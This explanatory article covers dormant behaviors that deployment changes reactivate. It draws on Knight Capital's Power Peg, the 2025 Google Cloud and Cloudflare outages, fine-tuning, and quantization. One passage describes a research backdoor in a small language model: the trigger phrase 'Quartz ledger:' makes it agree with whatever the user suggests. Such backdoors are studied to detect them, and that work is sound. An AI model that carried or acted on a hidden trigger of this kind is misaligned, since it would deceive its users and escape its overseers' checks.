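# Latent behaviors reactivated by deployment changes in AI systems

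## What it means for a behavior to lie dormant

A latent behavior is something a computer system can do but does not do under its present inputs and settings. It stays hidden until somebody changes the system or its surroundings, for example by installing new code, editing a configuration file, rewording a chatbot's instructions or training a model further. Engineers have long known about latent behaviors in ordinary software. AI systems make the problem harder because their behavior depends on both code and numbers produced by training, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code.

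A few lines from an imaginary shop's delivery program are enough to show the mechanism:

```
if flag == 1:
    charge = old_rate(parcel)
else:
    charge = new_rate(parcel)
```

The shop introduced `new_rate` last year and set `flag` to 0 everywhere, so every parcel since then has gone through the new function. Nobody deleted `old_rate`. Then a programmer who works on the checkout page needs a way to mark gift orders, finds a flag that is always 0, and decides that 1 will mean "wrap this as a gift". The checkout page starts setting the flag to 1 for gifts, and the wrapping department's software reads it correctly. But in the lines above, a 1 still leads to the old rate. The first customer who orders a gift pays the old delivery charge, although nobody has touched `old_rate` or the line that calls it. Tests would probably have missed this, because a test of the gift feature checks the wrapping,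 and the shop tests its delivery charges with the flag at 0.

The flag here is a feature flag, a setting that turns a piece of software on or off without installing new code. `old_rate` is dead code, meaning it is no longer supposed to run but is still present and, in this case, callable. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, recommends a convention under which "off" gives the old behavior and "on" the new one. This is sensible during a launch, but it makes the old function the fallback. In Hodgson's sample code, a flag name missing from the configuration counts as "off", so a typo in the name would also run the old function. Hodgson warns about badly managed flags by citing Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 2012 when a retired function called Power Peg ran again.

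To analyze an incident of this sort, engineers can identify what lay dormant (here, `old_rate`), what gated it, or kept it from running (the flag, as long as it stayed at 0), what changed (the meaning of the value 1), and what input then reached the dormant part (the first gift order). Separating the change from the input is useful because days or months can pass between them. If the shop sells no gifts until December, a change made in September looks harmless for three months, and by then the engineers who investigate will have a dozen more recent changes to suspect.

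Reliability engineers use similar terms. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) call a fault active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise, and they call the input that activates it the activation pattern. They also note that an external fault usually needs an existing weakness inside the system to do harm. In the shop, the reused flag would have been harmless if someone had deleted `old_rate`. Latent behavior is a somewhat broader notion than a dormant fault, because it includes code like `old_rate`, which was not a fault when the shop wrote it and computed what the shop then wanted.

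### Retired, never exercised, suppressed, planted

Some latent behaviors were once in regular use, but their owners stopped using them without removing them. `old_rate` is an example of this kind of retired behavior. Similarly, if an old dial alarm clock is put away with a flat battery and the alarm still set for five, it will go off at five when someone replaces the battery years later.

Never-exercised behavior has been in the system from the start, but no input has triggered it. Software contains a lot of code like this, especially for handling rare errors. Teams also ship such code knowingly. Hodgson describes flags that let unfinished and untested features ship to users as "latent code which may never be turned on".

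Only systems that learn can have a behavior suppressed by training. The system acquired the behavior at one stage, and later training made it rare or absent without erasing it. Similarly, someone who has lost a regional accent over ten years in another city may regain it after a weekend with relatives.

A planted behavior is one that somebody deliberately added, together with a condition that triggers it. For example, a colleague might edit the autocorrect on an unattended phone so that "regards" turns into something rude. The phone then works normally until its owner signs off a message with that word. Avižienis and colleagues list hostile versions, such as logic bombs and trapdoors, among malicious faults, but researchers also often plant harmless behaviors to study them.

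The origin of a dormant behavior matters because it determines who could have known about it. Someone once ran a retired function and may have documented it, though the environment it ran in may have changed since. There is no record of a function that was never used. Developers who train a model out of a behavior know which behavior they tried to remove, but may wrongly believe it is gone. Whoever plants a behavior knows about it and has a reason to hide it.

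### The layers of a deployed AI system

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or content filters. A chatbot's model is a language model, which takes the text so far and computes how likely each possible next token (a piece of text, often a word or part of one) is to follow. Several layers surround the model, and an operator can change most of them without changing the rest.

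| Layer | What it is | A change to this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds | Another round of training |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits that hold each weight | A 16-bit model goes into service at 4 bits |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model on chips, group users' requests and pick each next token | A new compiler, or a new way to divide requests among servers |
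| System prompt | Text that the operator places ahead of the user's messages | One sentence more or less |
| Tools | Other programs that the model can call, e.g. a search engine | Access to a new database |
| Configuration | Flags, limits, filters, and settings such as temperature, which governs how much chance enters the choice of tokens | A stricter or looser filter |

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems (2026)* counts the weights as part of the model. It excludes the system prompt, which can be a core component of the system but does not consist of learned numbers. An operator can therefore truthfully announce that the model has not changed even when users see different behavior. With only two versions of each of the six layers, there are 64 possible systems, and a safety test examines one or a handful of them.

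The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly using examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually in much smaller steps than in the original training. If W_ref is a block of weights before fine-tuning and W is the same block afterwards, the difference ΔW = W − W_ref is the entire change fine-tuning made to that block. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the new numbers in a separate adapter, which an operator can attach or leave off, much like a flag.

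A small change to a model's weights can hide an ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, showed this on small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They took a model that could count how often a certain letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using examples in which the two counts always differed by the same amount q. A model can pass such training by counting the old letter and adding q, without learning to count the new one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of addition a wrapper. If f is the original ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original kind of data, could bring the old output back. Their tasks were mostly artificial, with a check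 on models trained on simple children's stories, so the result shows that fine-tuning can work this way, but not how much of a large commercial model's training does.

The same work defines what it means for a model to have an ability that it does not show. The model has the ability if, at some layer inside the network, a simple linear readout gives the right answer for every input of the relevant kind, regardless of the model's final output. The definition is deliberately limited to relevant inputs. An 8-bit adding circuit, for example, can add, but only numbers that fit into 8 bits.

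Quantization makes a model smaller and cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer bits. Each weight is rounded to a nearby permitted value, and 4 bits allow only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and fine-tuning has moved a weight from 0.26 to 0.34. Both numbers round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. If fine-tuning instead moved the weight from 0.34 to 0.36, the rounded values would be 0.3 and 0.4, and a change of 0.02 would become one of 0.1. Over a whole model, such effects may largely cancel. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy (2026)* examined a model that had learned a preference for pandas from number sequences written by another model, and found that quantization preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning difference but still reshaped the preference. *The Illusion of Equivalency (2026)* argues that overall test scores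 are a poor safeguard against such changes, because versions with similar accuracy can differ on individual questions. For example, if two versions each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, there may be as many as 40 questions that only one of them gets right.

A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only under a condition, called the trigger, chosen by whoever planted it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example in which a small model names Lima as the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model instead agrees with whatever the user suggested. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the unwanted behavior. In a working backdoor of this type, the rate is close to 100% when the trigger is present, while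 accuracy on ordinary questions is unchanged, at about 88% for Khilar's models. Guessing the trigger phrase is impractical because it is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly six billion billion combinations of that length alone.

### Old behavior or new bug

A regression is something that an earlier version of a program did correctly and a later version does not. To the user, a reactivated behavior and a newly introduced bug are both regressions, because the delivery charge was right yesterday and is wrong today. Undoing the latest change fixes both, so it doesn't show which one occurred. To find out, a programmer can run the earlier version with the flag set to 1 by hand. Last year's program then runs `old_rate`, which shows that the behavior was already there. If the programmer had instead mistyped a number in `new_rate`, no setting of last year's program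 would have produced the wrong charge.

*SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) traced the history of 559 Linux kernel bugs that Google's automatic tester Syzbot had found by feeding the kernel random inputs. The researchers rebuilt old versions of both the kernel and the tester to establish when each bug was introduced and when Syzbot first became able to find it. About 68% of the bugs had been hidden from Syzbot for a time. The average bug was hidden for 331 days, then findable for only 74 days before Syzbot found it. One bug was in a joystick driver, which kept using the address of a piece of memory after freeing it. The address usually still pointed somewhere valid. Then a programmer working on an unrelated file system made certain small objects in memory more compact, and the same address now pointed out of bounds.

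Only some of the hidden bugs fit that pattern. Changes to the kernel exposed 118 of the 559, and another 79 had been hidden by a different bug that blocked the tester first. Better bug-finding tools revealed 184 more. A manual check of these attributions for 50 bugs found 44 correct. Even a change to the kernel may only make an existing failure visible. Certain USB requests had been failing silently since 2015, and Syzbot reported the problem in 2021, two days after a programmer added a warning. That bug was dormant only in a loose sense, because a strictly latent behavior has not been running. The literature on predicting defects uses the loose sense too. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) defines a dormant defect as one that people discover several releases after its introduction, even though it may have been doing damage all along.

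The distinction is harder to draw when no edit to the code introduced the problem. In *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021) separate intrinsic bugs, which trace back to an identifiable change in a project's own code history, from extrinsic ones, whose cause lies outside it, such as in another company's library or a changed requirement. They manually checked 1,880 supposed bugs in the cloud software OpenStack, classed 11.3% as extrinsic and found that 29.1% were not bugs. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) classes as extrinsic a case very close to the shop's, in which a team implements a new requirement but leaves the old feature in, and the old feature now counts as a bug. Whether the mistake in the shop was keeping `old_rate`, reusing the flag or failing to search for other uses of it depends partly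 on which repair one has in mind.

People may also disagree about whether the behavior is wrong. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) used language models to sort 428 reports about JavaScript packages. At best, the models matched the human label 90.7% of the time on where a bug came from, but only 87.1% of the time on whether there was a bug at all.

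A trained model often has no switch that an investigator can flip in the earlier version to check whether a behavior was already there. Fine-tuning can uncover an old ability or teach a new one, and the evidence for either is a matter of degree. If a model regains an ability in a few steps when a comparable model without that history needs thousands of examples to learn it, the ability was very likely still there. If both need about the same amount of training, it probably was not, and many results will fall in between. Prompts raise a different problem, since a language model will produce almost any text if asked in enough detail, and in that thin sense every behavior is latent in it. The term is informative only when the change did not itself spell out the behavior. For example, a chatbot that turns rude after an edit about the length of its answers had the rudeness available beforehand,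 whereas one that turns rude because its new system prompt demands it is following instructions.

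## Knight Capital, 2012: a retired trading function runs again

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital's Power Peg function began sending orders to the stock market after nine years out of use. Knight, a trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm, sets out the technical details. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

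### How Power Peg came back

Power Peg was part of SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS received a "parent" order from another Knight system and sent one or more "child" orders to fill it. While Knight used Power Peg, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where setting a flag could still activate it.

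In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS because another application needed it. The move cut Power Peg off from the count. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards, and since no orders used it, the fault had no effect for seven years. In a much simplified form, Power Peg had been a loop like this:

```
while shares_filled < shares_ordered:
    send(child_order)
```

If a customer ordered 1,000 shares and SMARS bought them in lots of 100, `shares_filled` used to reach 1,000 after ten trades, and the loop ended. After 2005, the loop no longer increased `shares_filled`, so Power Peg would keep buying for as long as it ran.

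The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to give small investors better prices, on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote new code for the program, which was to replace Power Peg in SMARS and take over its flag, so that a "yes" would now call the new code. Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same update, so reusing the flag was safe as long as the update reached every server. Knight began installing the update on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

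When the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, the seven updated servers handled the program's orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence without recording that the customers' orders had already been filled. Another part of Knight's systems recorded this but did not pass the information to SMARS.

Power Peg processed only 212 customer orders. From these, SMARS made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second and 19,000 per customer order. (The figure in the SEC's press release is more than 4 million orders, while the SEC's order lists "millions" of orders and 4 million executions, or completed trades.) Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks and was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more in shares than it owned and had to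 buy them back. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume.

### Why removing the new code made matters worse

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. They went through eight sets of software before they found it, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg News that month. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This restored Power Peg on those servers, and further customer orders activated it there too.

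Undoing an update, or rolling it back, is often a sensible first response because the previous version worked the day before. But Knight's previous version had worked at a time when no orders called Power Peg. A reader's comment on Doug Seven's *Knightmare* (2014), a popular retelling, suggested that the flag was a field in each order's data, and the SEC's phrase "orders sent with the repurposed flag" supports this. If so, other Knight systems set the flag before orders reached SMARS and kept setting it after the rollback. The combination of old code and flagged orders that had caused the trouble on one server now existed on all eight. If the other systems had stopped setting the flag, Power Peg would have received no further orders, with or without a rollback. The SEC does not say when the rollback happened or divide the loss among the servers, so it is unclear how much damage the rollback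 added.

### Warnings and limits that did not stop the trading

The first signs of trouble were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight staff before the market opened. SMARS was processing some orders for early trading from about 8:01 a.m., and the emails cited the error "Power Peg disabled". These orders were separate from the 212 that later caused the loss, but the same incomplete update caused the emails. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally review such messages as they came in. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or during the search for the fault.

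Knight also had limits that might have contained the damage, but none could stop SMARS. One capped the price of an order at 9.5% above or below the best price in the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were due to take part in the opening auction, such as the 212 orders. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block new orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held trades from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

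Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct market access to have controls against erroneous orders.

### Two details that accounts disagree on

Some accounts, including Popper's (2012) New York Times report, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, use the loss figure that Knight announced the day after the incident. In its third-quarter results, Knight reported $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees, a total of $461.1 million. The SEC's figure of "over $460 million" is close to this total, although the SEC attributes the whole sum to the unwanted positions.

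The SEC order describes Power Peg as a former function of the order router which, when it worked, stopped once a customer's order was complete. Nothing in the order supports a more misleading claim, that Power Peg was a test program built to buy high and sell low so that Knight could see how its other software reacted to moving prices. That claim probably goes back to a guess by Nanex, a market data firm, which International Business Times reported within about a week of the incident. Nanex had seen rapid alternating trades in shares such as Exelon's, in which someone bought at the higher of the two quoted prices and almost immediately sold at the lower, and concluded that Knight had accidentally released its testing software into the live market. Knight's final positions do not fit this theory well, because a program that sold whatever it had just bought would have ended the morning with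 few shares, not billions of dollars' worth.

*The Knight Capital Disaster*, which relies partly on second- or third-hand accounts from insiders, more plausibly describes Power Peg as a type of order for traders who quoted prices by hand. The order kept an offer open at a fixed price and renewed it each time someone accepted, up to a very large total. The details may be unreliable, since this account gives the number of servers as ten and the SEC gives it as eight. But if Power Peg was an ordinary trading tool, keeping test software away from live servers would not have prevented the accident, because it was the loss of its counter that made the function dangerous.

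### Allspaw's objection

In its order, the SEC names measures that could have prevented the loss, including a second check of the servers, a procedure for acting on the emails and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, objected to using the order to explain the accident in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He argues that saying what people should have done describes events that never happened, which cannot explain why they acted as they did. People do what makes sense to them, given their goals and what they can see at the time. Someone who knows the outcome will also find the warning signs far more easily than the staff could. Allspaw asks whether the emails would look as bad if there had been one of them, or 10,000, and whether anyone would think Knight imprudent if it had lost $1,000. He also finds the rollback unsurprising,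 since most engineers would consider returning to the last version that worked.

This is a convincing account of how to understand people's decisions. The order does not explain, for example, why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code. But "what if" questions are also useful for finding out what an accident depended on, which does not require blaming anyone. The table applies them to the main conditions.

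| Condition | What would have happened without it | What staff could have seen beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Power Peg stayed on the servers after 2003 | The flag would have had no old function to call | The programmers knew the code was there, since they planned to delete it |
| Power Peg lost its counter in 2005 | It would probably have filled each order and stopped | Only a test of a function that nobody used would have revealed this |
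| The new code reused the old flag | The new orders would not have called Power Peg | The reuse was plain to see, but looked safe if the old code was going away |
| One server missed the update | All eight servers would have handled the orders correctly | A comparison of the servers would have shown it, and the emails hinted at it |
| No automatic limit stopped SMARS | Power Peg would still have run, but for a shorter time | Knight could have found this gap by asking what would happen if SMARS failed |

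The first four conditions were each necessary for the runaway trading, and the fifth for its size. The rollback was not necessary, because the eighth server was already sending unwanted orders. The emails were the last good chance to prevent the loss, though they did not cause it. It is hard to say how good that chance was, because the emails named a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier, which may have meant little to the recipients. It is also unclear from the order whether similar messages arrived on ordinary days.

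Varma (2013), in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, considers the untested change of 2005 the biggest failure and the missed server perhaps the least serious. The ranking is reasonable because someone will eventually forget to copy a file, and if the counter had still worked, that mistake would probably have meant only that one server handled some orders in an outdated way. Knight could also have avoided the danger without testing unused code by deleting Power Peg and its flag in 2003.

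The missing limit is harder to excuse as a flaw visible only in hindsight. A commenter on Allspaw's post pointed out that the SEC had required controls at this point in the system two years before the accident. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact, and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about which thresholds were "appropriate". But Knight had no firm-wide limit at all that would automatically block orders. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not broadly review whether others could send erroneous orders.

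Varma doubts that SMARS needed controls of its own, because a routine that only other programs call does not normally repeat their checks. A bank's software, for example, does not ask for the customer's password again at every step. But the orders that entered SMARS were genuine and the error arose inside it, so no earlier check could have caught it. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which could have detected the excess very quickly.

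The insider account in *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that the tests for Power Peg began to fail during the changes of 2005, and that programmers deleted them because nobody used the function any more. According to the account, the technician in 2012 ran a script that was meant to update every server, but the script skipped one that was down for maintenance and still reported success. Knight then tested the new kind of order on a live server that happened to have the new code, and the test passed. If this account is accurate, the technician had good reason to think the job was done. A second technician would have caught the mistake only by checking the servers directly, because the script's report was wrong.

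## Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025: configuration changes reach untested code

Power Peg had worked properly before Knight retired it, unlike the code that brought down Google Cloud on June 12, 2025. Google had installed that code region by region, but it had never run on live traffic. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic and filters out attacks, had two similar outages later that year, on November 18 and December 5. In all three cases, engineers changed a setting or some data, and software that had worked for weeks or years failed within minutes.

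### Google Cloud, June 12: a quota check that had never run

Service Control, a Google program, checks requests to the company's cloud services against policies, including quotas on how much a customer may use. On May 29, Google added code to it for further quota checks and rolled it out one region at a time. Part of the new code was faulty, but that part could run only after a certain policy change, which nobody made during the rollout. Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, describes this part as "never exercised".

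At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with some fields mistakenly left blank went into the database tables that Service Control reads. Google manages quotas globally, so the database copied the new policy to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when its new code tried to use the missing data, an error that ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, identifies as a null pointer dereference. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

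Google said the code lacked error handling and a feature flag. Error handling could have caught the blank field and, for example, skipped the extra check. A feature flag would have kept the code off until engineers turned it on, usually for one group of users at a time. Google had built in a "red button" for turning the new check off. This shortened the outage but could not have prevented it, because the check was on until someone pressed the button. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, Google's engineers began work on the incident within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had the red button ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere within 40.

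Google wrote that with a flag, staff would have caught the problem in staging, before the code reached customers. Ventrata, a Google customer, reposted this passage on its status page. The claim is plausible, but it assumes that someone would have tried a policy with blank fields while the new check was on for only a few internal projects. If staff had tried only complete policies, they would have seen no problem and turned the check on everywhere, and blank fields arriving later would have caused the same failure.

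Feature flags can themselves be set incorrectly. On May 19, ten days before the quota code shipped, a configuration change mistakenly disabled one in Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual computers. Google Cloud (2025) reported that the resulting problems lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

### Cloudflare, November 18: a file outgrows its limit

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to give every web request a score that indicates whether it comes from a person or a bot. The model computes the score from features, which are individual traits of the request. Every five minutes, Cloudflare regenerates the file that lists these features and sends it to all its servers so that the model can keep up with new kinds of attack. On November 18, this file grew too long, and the software that routes traffic on the servers began to fail. Cloudflare (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November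 18, 2025*, calls the outage its worst since 2019.

The cause was a change to database permissions. To build the file, a program queried the database system for the names of all the columns in a certain table. The query specified the table but not its database, which made no difference as long as the account running the query could see only one database, `default`. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see the underlying tables in a second database, `r0`. From then on, the query returned columns from both databases, and the file filled with duplicates.

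The routing software, or proxy, reserves memory for the features in advance and accepts no more than 200. Cloudflare used about 60, so the limit looked generous. (Cloudflare puts the growth at somewhat more than double. Doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare does not explain how the count passed 200.)

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and the two failed differently. The new proxy, written in the programming language Rust, checked the number of features and correctly found it too high. But the next step called `unwrap`, which takes the result of an operation if it succeeded and stops the program if it did not, so visitors got an error page. The dormant behavior was the way the program handled a failed check.

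The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots blocked large numbers of real people, while customers who did not use the score noticed nothing. An operator who watched only for error messages would have missed this second failure. A change to database permissions had caused it, and few people would think to test such a change against a bot detector.

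The investigation was slow because the network kept recovering. Engineers were updating the database machines gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file when it ran on an updated machine and a good file when it ran on an old one. Staff suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. The first errors appeared between 11:20 and 11:28. Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

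### Cloudflare, December 5: a kill switch meets a new kind of rule

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed security hole in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its firewall had to inspect larger requests, so engineers began to raise the memory available for each request from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers followed standard procedure and turned it off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule.

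The firewall works through a list of rules, each of which selects some traffic and applies an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" makes the firewall work through another list of rules, and the testing tool depended on a rule of this kind. Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. The switch correctly made the firewall skip the rule. The failure came a moment later, when the old proxy gathered the results. Cloudflare (2025) published the faulty lines, written in the language Lua, in *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*. Slightly simplified and with shorter names, they amount to this:

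```
if outcome.action == "execute" then
  outcome.execute.results = all_results[outcome.execute.position]
end
```

`outcome` records what happened with one rule. The first line checks whether its "action" field contains the word "execute". If it does, the second line reads `outcome.execute`, a smaller record that should be attached to `outcome`. It uses a number in that record to find the other rules' results in a long list, then copies them into the smaller record.

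When an "execute" rule has run, its result record contains a second, smaller record. After the kill switch made the firewall skip the rule, the main record still had "execute" in its action field, but the smaller record was missing. The second line of code then tried to read a field from that missing record. Lua calls a missing value `nil`, so the error message described an attempt to index "a nil value". The proxy stopped processing the request and returned an error page.

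A slightly longer first line would have avoided the crash:

```
if outcome.action == "execute" and outcome.execute then
```

The mistake had been in the code for many years. Unlike Google's faulty code, these lines were in regular use, and only the combination of an "execute" rule and a kill switch was new. Software teams often measure how thoroughly they test by counting the lines that run during tests. By that measure, a single test with an ordinary "execute" rule would have covered both lines.

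The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network a minute later. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers had undone the change everywhere by 09:12. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and hit customers who still used the old proxy with Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Undoing the change ended the outage, unlike at Knight, because the previous settings did not trigger the faulty code.

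Cloudflare points out that languages with strong type systems, which require programmers to state what kind of data each variable can hold, prevent mistakes like the December bug, and that its new proxy, written in Rust, did not have it. However, the Rust proxy was the one that crashed in November. Rust requires programmers to acknowledge that an operation may fail, but they can do so by writing `unwrap` instead of handling the failure.

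### Why gradual rollout gave no protection

A gradual rollout is in effect a test on live traffic. Engineers install new code for a small share of users, watch the error rate, and continue only if it stays normal. This catches a bug only if something triggers it while few users have the new code. Suppose a company has 20 regions and updates one a day. If the new code crashes on its first request, only one region fails before the company stops the rollout. But if it crashes only on an unusual kind of policy, it may reach all 20 regions without trouble. When the first such policy arrives on day 21 and spreads to every region at once, all 20 fail.

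Google rolled out the code gradually, but the data that broke it spread at once. Both Cloudflare outages also combined slow and fast changes.

| Outage | What spread gradually | What spread at once | Reason for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 12 | The quota-checking code | A policy with blank fields | Quotas apply worldwide |
| Cloudflare, November 18 | New database permissions | The bot detector's feature file | Attackers change tactics quickly |
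| Cloudflare, December 5 | A larger memory allowance | The command to turn off the testing tool | A kill switch must stop a bad rule fast |

The gradual part even did some harm in November, since the half-updated database produced good and bad files by turns and misled the investigators.

Engineers had sensible reasons for sending each of these items quickly. A kill switch that takes a day to reach every server does little against a rule that is blocking customers now. After the November outage, Cloudflare's list of remedies included more global kill switches. The next outage, on December 5, began when engineers used a kill switch. The company was also working on staged rollout for configuration data but had not finished it by then.

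Companies run many copies of a program so that others can take over if one fails. This did not help either, because every copy had the same code and received the same data. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) describes such failures as cascading bugs, in which one error disables the main system and its backups because both run the same software.

Checking the data before sending it out could have stopped two of the three outages, because a simple test would have found the blank fields in Google's policy and the excess rows in Cloudflare's file. The same test would have found nothing wrong on December 5, because "off" was a permitted value for the rule and the error was in the code that handled it. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2020) criticizes existing tools for checking only the values of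 settings and missing changes that make the code fail. It proposes testing new settings together with the program that uses them.

### Latent configuration errors

Settings can also contain dormant faults. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, use the term latent configuration error for a wrong setting that the program neither uses nor checks until some special occasion. One of their examples is Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages to deliver them faster. An administrator had entered the wrong location for a helper program. Squid ran normally for days until it needed the setting to archive its log files, and then hung for more than seven hours. Finding the cause took 48 hours, 26 rounds of correspondence and two wrong patches. The developers then made Squid check at startup that the file existed, but the check would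 not detect a file of the wrong type or one that Squid had no permission to use.

Xu and colleagues also had data on customers' configuration problems at a large, unnamed US storage company. Latent errors made up 47.6% of all cases but 75% of the most severe ones, and took about 30% longer to diagnose on average. The severity makes sense because many rarely used settings are for emergencies. If the address of a backup server is wrong, for example, nobody finds out until the main server has failed and the program cannot reach the backup.

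The researchers read the source code of six widely used systems to see how well they guard against this, examining 182 settings that matter for reliability and maintenance. The share of settings without dedicated checking code ranged from 14.0% in the database MySQL to 93.2% in the file system HDFS. A program can also expose a wrong value immediately by using the setting at startup. Counting such early use as a check, between 4.7% and 38.6% of the settings, depending on the system, still had no early check. At startup, the researchers' tool PCheck takes the code that will later use a setting and runs it in a protected environment. It caught more than three quarters of 58 real latent errors.

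### How many outages begin with a change

Several studies have counted the causes of outages. Gunawi and colleagues searched the web for news and company reports about 32 services, including Gmail and Netflix. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on the postmortems its engineers write after incidents. Two newer studies examine AI services at Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers the years up to early 2024, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers three months of 2025.

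| Study | Sample | Coding of causes | Share due to configuration or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 outages, 2009–2015; cause known for 242 | At least four researchers reviewed each outage and could give it several labels | Upgrades 16% and configuration 10% of all cause labels |
| Google | Thousands of postmortems, 2010–2017 | A standard template records the trigger separately from the root cause | New program versions 37% and new configurations 31% of triggers |
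| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents, June 2020 to February 2024; number withheld | Two researchers chose the most prominent cause | Configuration 24.5% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents, April to June 2025 | Engineers chose the cause that came first in the incident summary | Model configuration 16%, or about 21% with misconfigured deployment templates |

Google's two figures add up to 68%, close to a better-known estimate from its reliability engineers that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. Romain repeats that estimate in *Error Budgets* without giving a sample or a definition. The 68% is the highest share in the table partly because it counts triggers. If a new configuration exposes an old bug, Google records the configuration as the trigger, whereas a study of root causes might record only the bug. But a new program version can also introduce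 a new bug, and the list of triggers does not separate old bugs from new ones. Latent behavior exposed by an update could therefore account for most of the 68% or only a small part of it.

The percentages from Gunawi and colleagues look low because they are shares of labels, and the 242 outages with a known cause have 340 labels. Upgrades played a part in 22% of those outages and configuration in 14%. Seven outages had both labels, so 81, or a third, had at least one. Thirteen outages combined a configuration problem with a software bug, one of the two most frequent pairs. These thirteen are the most likely to resemble the 2025 outages, although the labels do not show whether the configuration problem or the bug came first, and in some cases a bug had produced the bad configuration.

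An outage at Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2014 began when an operator, during an upgrade, mistakenly turned on a setting for blob storage across the entire infrastructure. Microsoft had tested the setting only on table storage, a different kind, and the change exposed bugs in the blob servers. This closely resembles what happened at Cloudflare in December 2025. Gunawi and colleagues labeled the Azure outage as an upgrade, a configuration problem, a human error and a bug, but they had no label for a bug that existed before the upgrade.

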